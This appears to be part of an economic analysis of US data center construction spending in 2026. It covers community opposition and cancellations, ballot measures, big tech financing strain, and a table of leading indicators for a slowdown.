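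Large technology companies are the least exposed to delays in getting electrical equipment and power. They order transformers and switchgear before construction begins, pay suppliers in advance to hold a place in the queue, and increasingly generate power on site.

### Local opposition

Community opposition stopped sixteen data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to a count by the climate company Relae (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted in the quarter at $64 billion.

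Other counts also show a steep rise since 2023. The publication Heatmap found two cancellations after local opposition that year, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Counts that include delays are much higher, but they don't rise every quarter. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter. The group's second-quarter count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

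If construction was 23% of the cost, as in the earlier campus budget, the $64 billion halted in the third quarter included about $15 billion of construction. Spread over two years, that is a little over $7 billion a year, or 7% of October's pace. Losing that much every quarter would matter a great deal. But some of the halted construction may still happen elsewhere, because developers often withdraw a proposal before a vote and take it to a county more likely to approve it.

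Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition mostly kills projects with no equipment on order and no grid agreement, and that the places passing moratoriums had little construction under way. Their example was Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban in April. The argument has weakened somewhat since June. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has ordered a statewide moratorium on new large data centers, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments restricting data centers before any developer has proposed one. Smaller projects can still go ahead. A $74.5 million center for research and education, exempt from New York's moratorium, broke ground in November (Obando, 2026, *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5M Empire AI New York data center*).

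On November 3, voters in ten states sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures to restrict their construction. Political Wire reported CNBC's count in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures' direct effect is local, but officials elsewhere can also see from the results that they can lose votes by approving a data center.

Opposition takes the longest of the three limits to affect the spending figure, because it mainly affects projects that haven't started. If the November votes stop a data center that would have broken ground in July 2027, only 15% of the lost work would have fallen in 2027 and 65% in 2028, on the profile used here. The ballot measures probably won't noticeably affect the Census data for the first half of 2027, so strong spending in those months won't show that the votes had no effect.

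### Money

The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). They spend more on long-lived assets than their operations bring in as cash, and have to cover the difference from savings or by borrowing. Their building plans therefore depend more on investors' goodwill than they did when profits covered the full cost.

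Investors have become more nervous. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). The big technology companies kept their combined spending plans for 2026 roughly unchanged in October, but that was before the worst of the sell-off, so it is weak evidence of how they will respond.

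A loss of financing could show up in the spending figures faster than anything else. If a lender stops paying for a half-built data center, crews leave and that month's spending falls, though imputation might hide part of the drop for a while. Projects by smaller developers that depend on loans and a single tenant are most at risk. None of the actual delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe came from a lack of money.

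A technology company with a large existing business is more likely to finish the campus it has begun and delay the next one. Construction starts would then fall within a few months, and spending would fall six months to a year later. If the autumn's drop in share prices has this effect, the Census figure should begin to weaken in the second half of 2027.

### What to watch

The signs below are listed roughly in the order they would appear in an ordinary slowdown. The thresholds are judgments based on the figures above, and none is enough on its own.

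| Sign | Usual lead over spending | Latest reading | Reading that would mark a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center projects entering planning, from Dodge | 12 to 18 months | Weaker in August 2026, after a gain in July | Declines in three consecutive months |
| Technology companies' capital spending plans | About a year | $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026 | Plans for 2027 below that range |
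| Canceled projects | 6 to 18 months | 16 in the third quarter | Several that already had land, power and permits |
| Starts, 12-month average | 6 to 12 months | About $10.6 billion a month in July | Below $9 billion a month |
| Backlog of contractors with data center work | Up to a year | 11.5 months in October | Below 10 months |
| Census annual rate | None | $105.2 billion in October | Below the rate of three months earlier, and still below it after revision |

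The planning measure is part of the Dodge Momentum Index, which tracks nonresidential buildings entering planning. Construction Dive reported that weaker data center planning held the index back in August, but one weak month after a strong one is little evidence of a lasting slowdown.

Construction starts need to average roughly $9 billion a month to support October's annual spending rate of $105.2 billion, which is $8.8 billion a month. The 12-month average of starts is a safer guide than the six-month average, which fell from $12.0 billion in May to about $9.8 billion in July mainly because it no longer included January's two giant projects.

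How much a cancellation affects spending depends on how far along the project was. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project fairly safe once it has at least two of land, a power source and approved permits. Losing a hundred proposals that have none of these would affect spending less than abandoning a few sites already under construction.

The year-over-year growth rate, which most news reports lead with, would turn last, up to a year after spending stopped growing.
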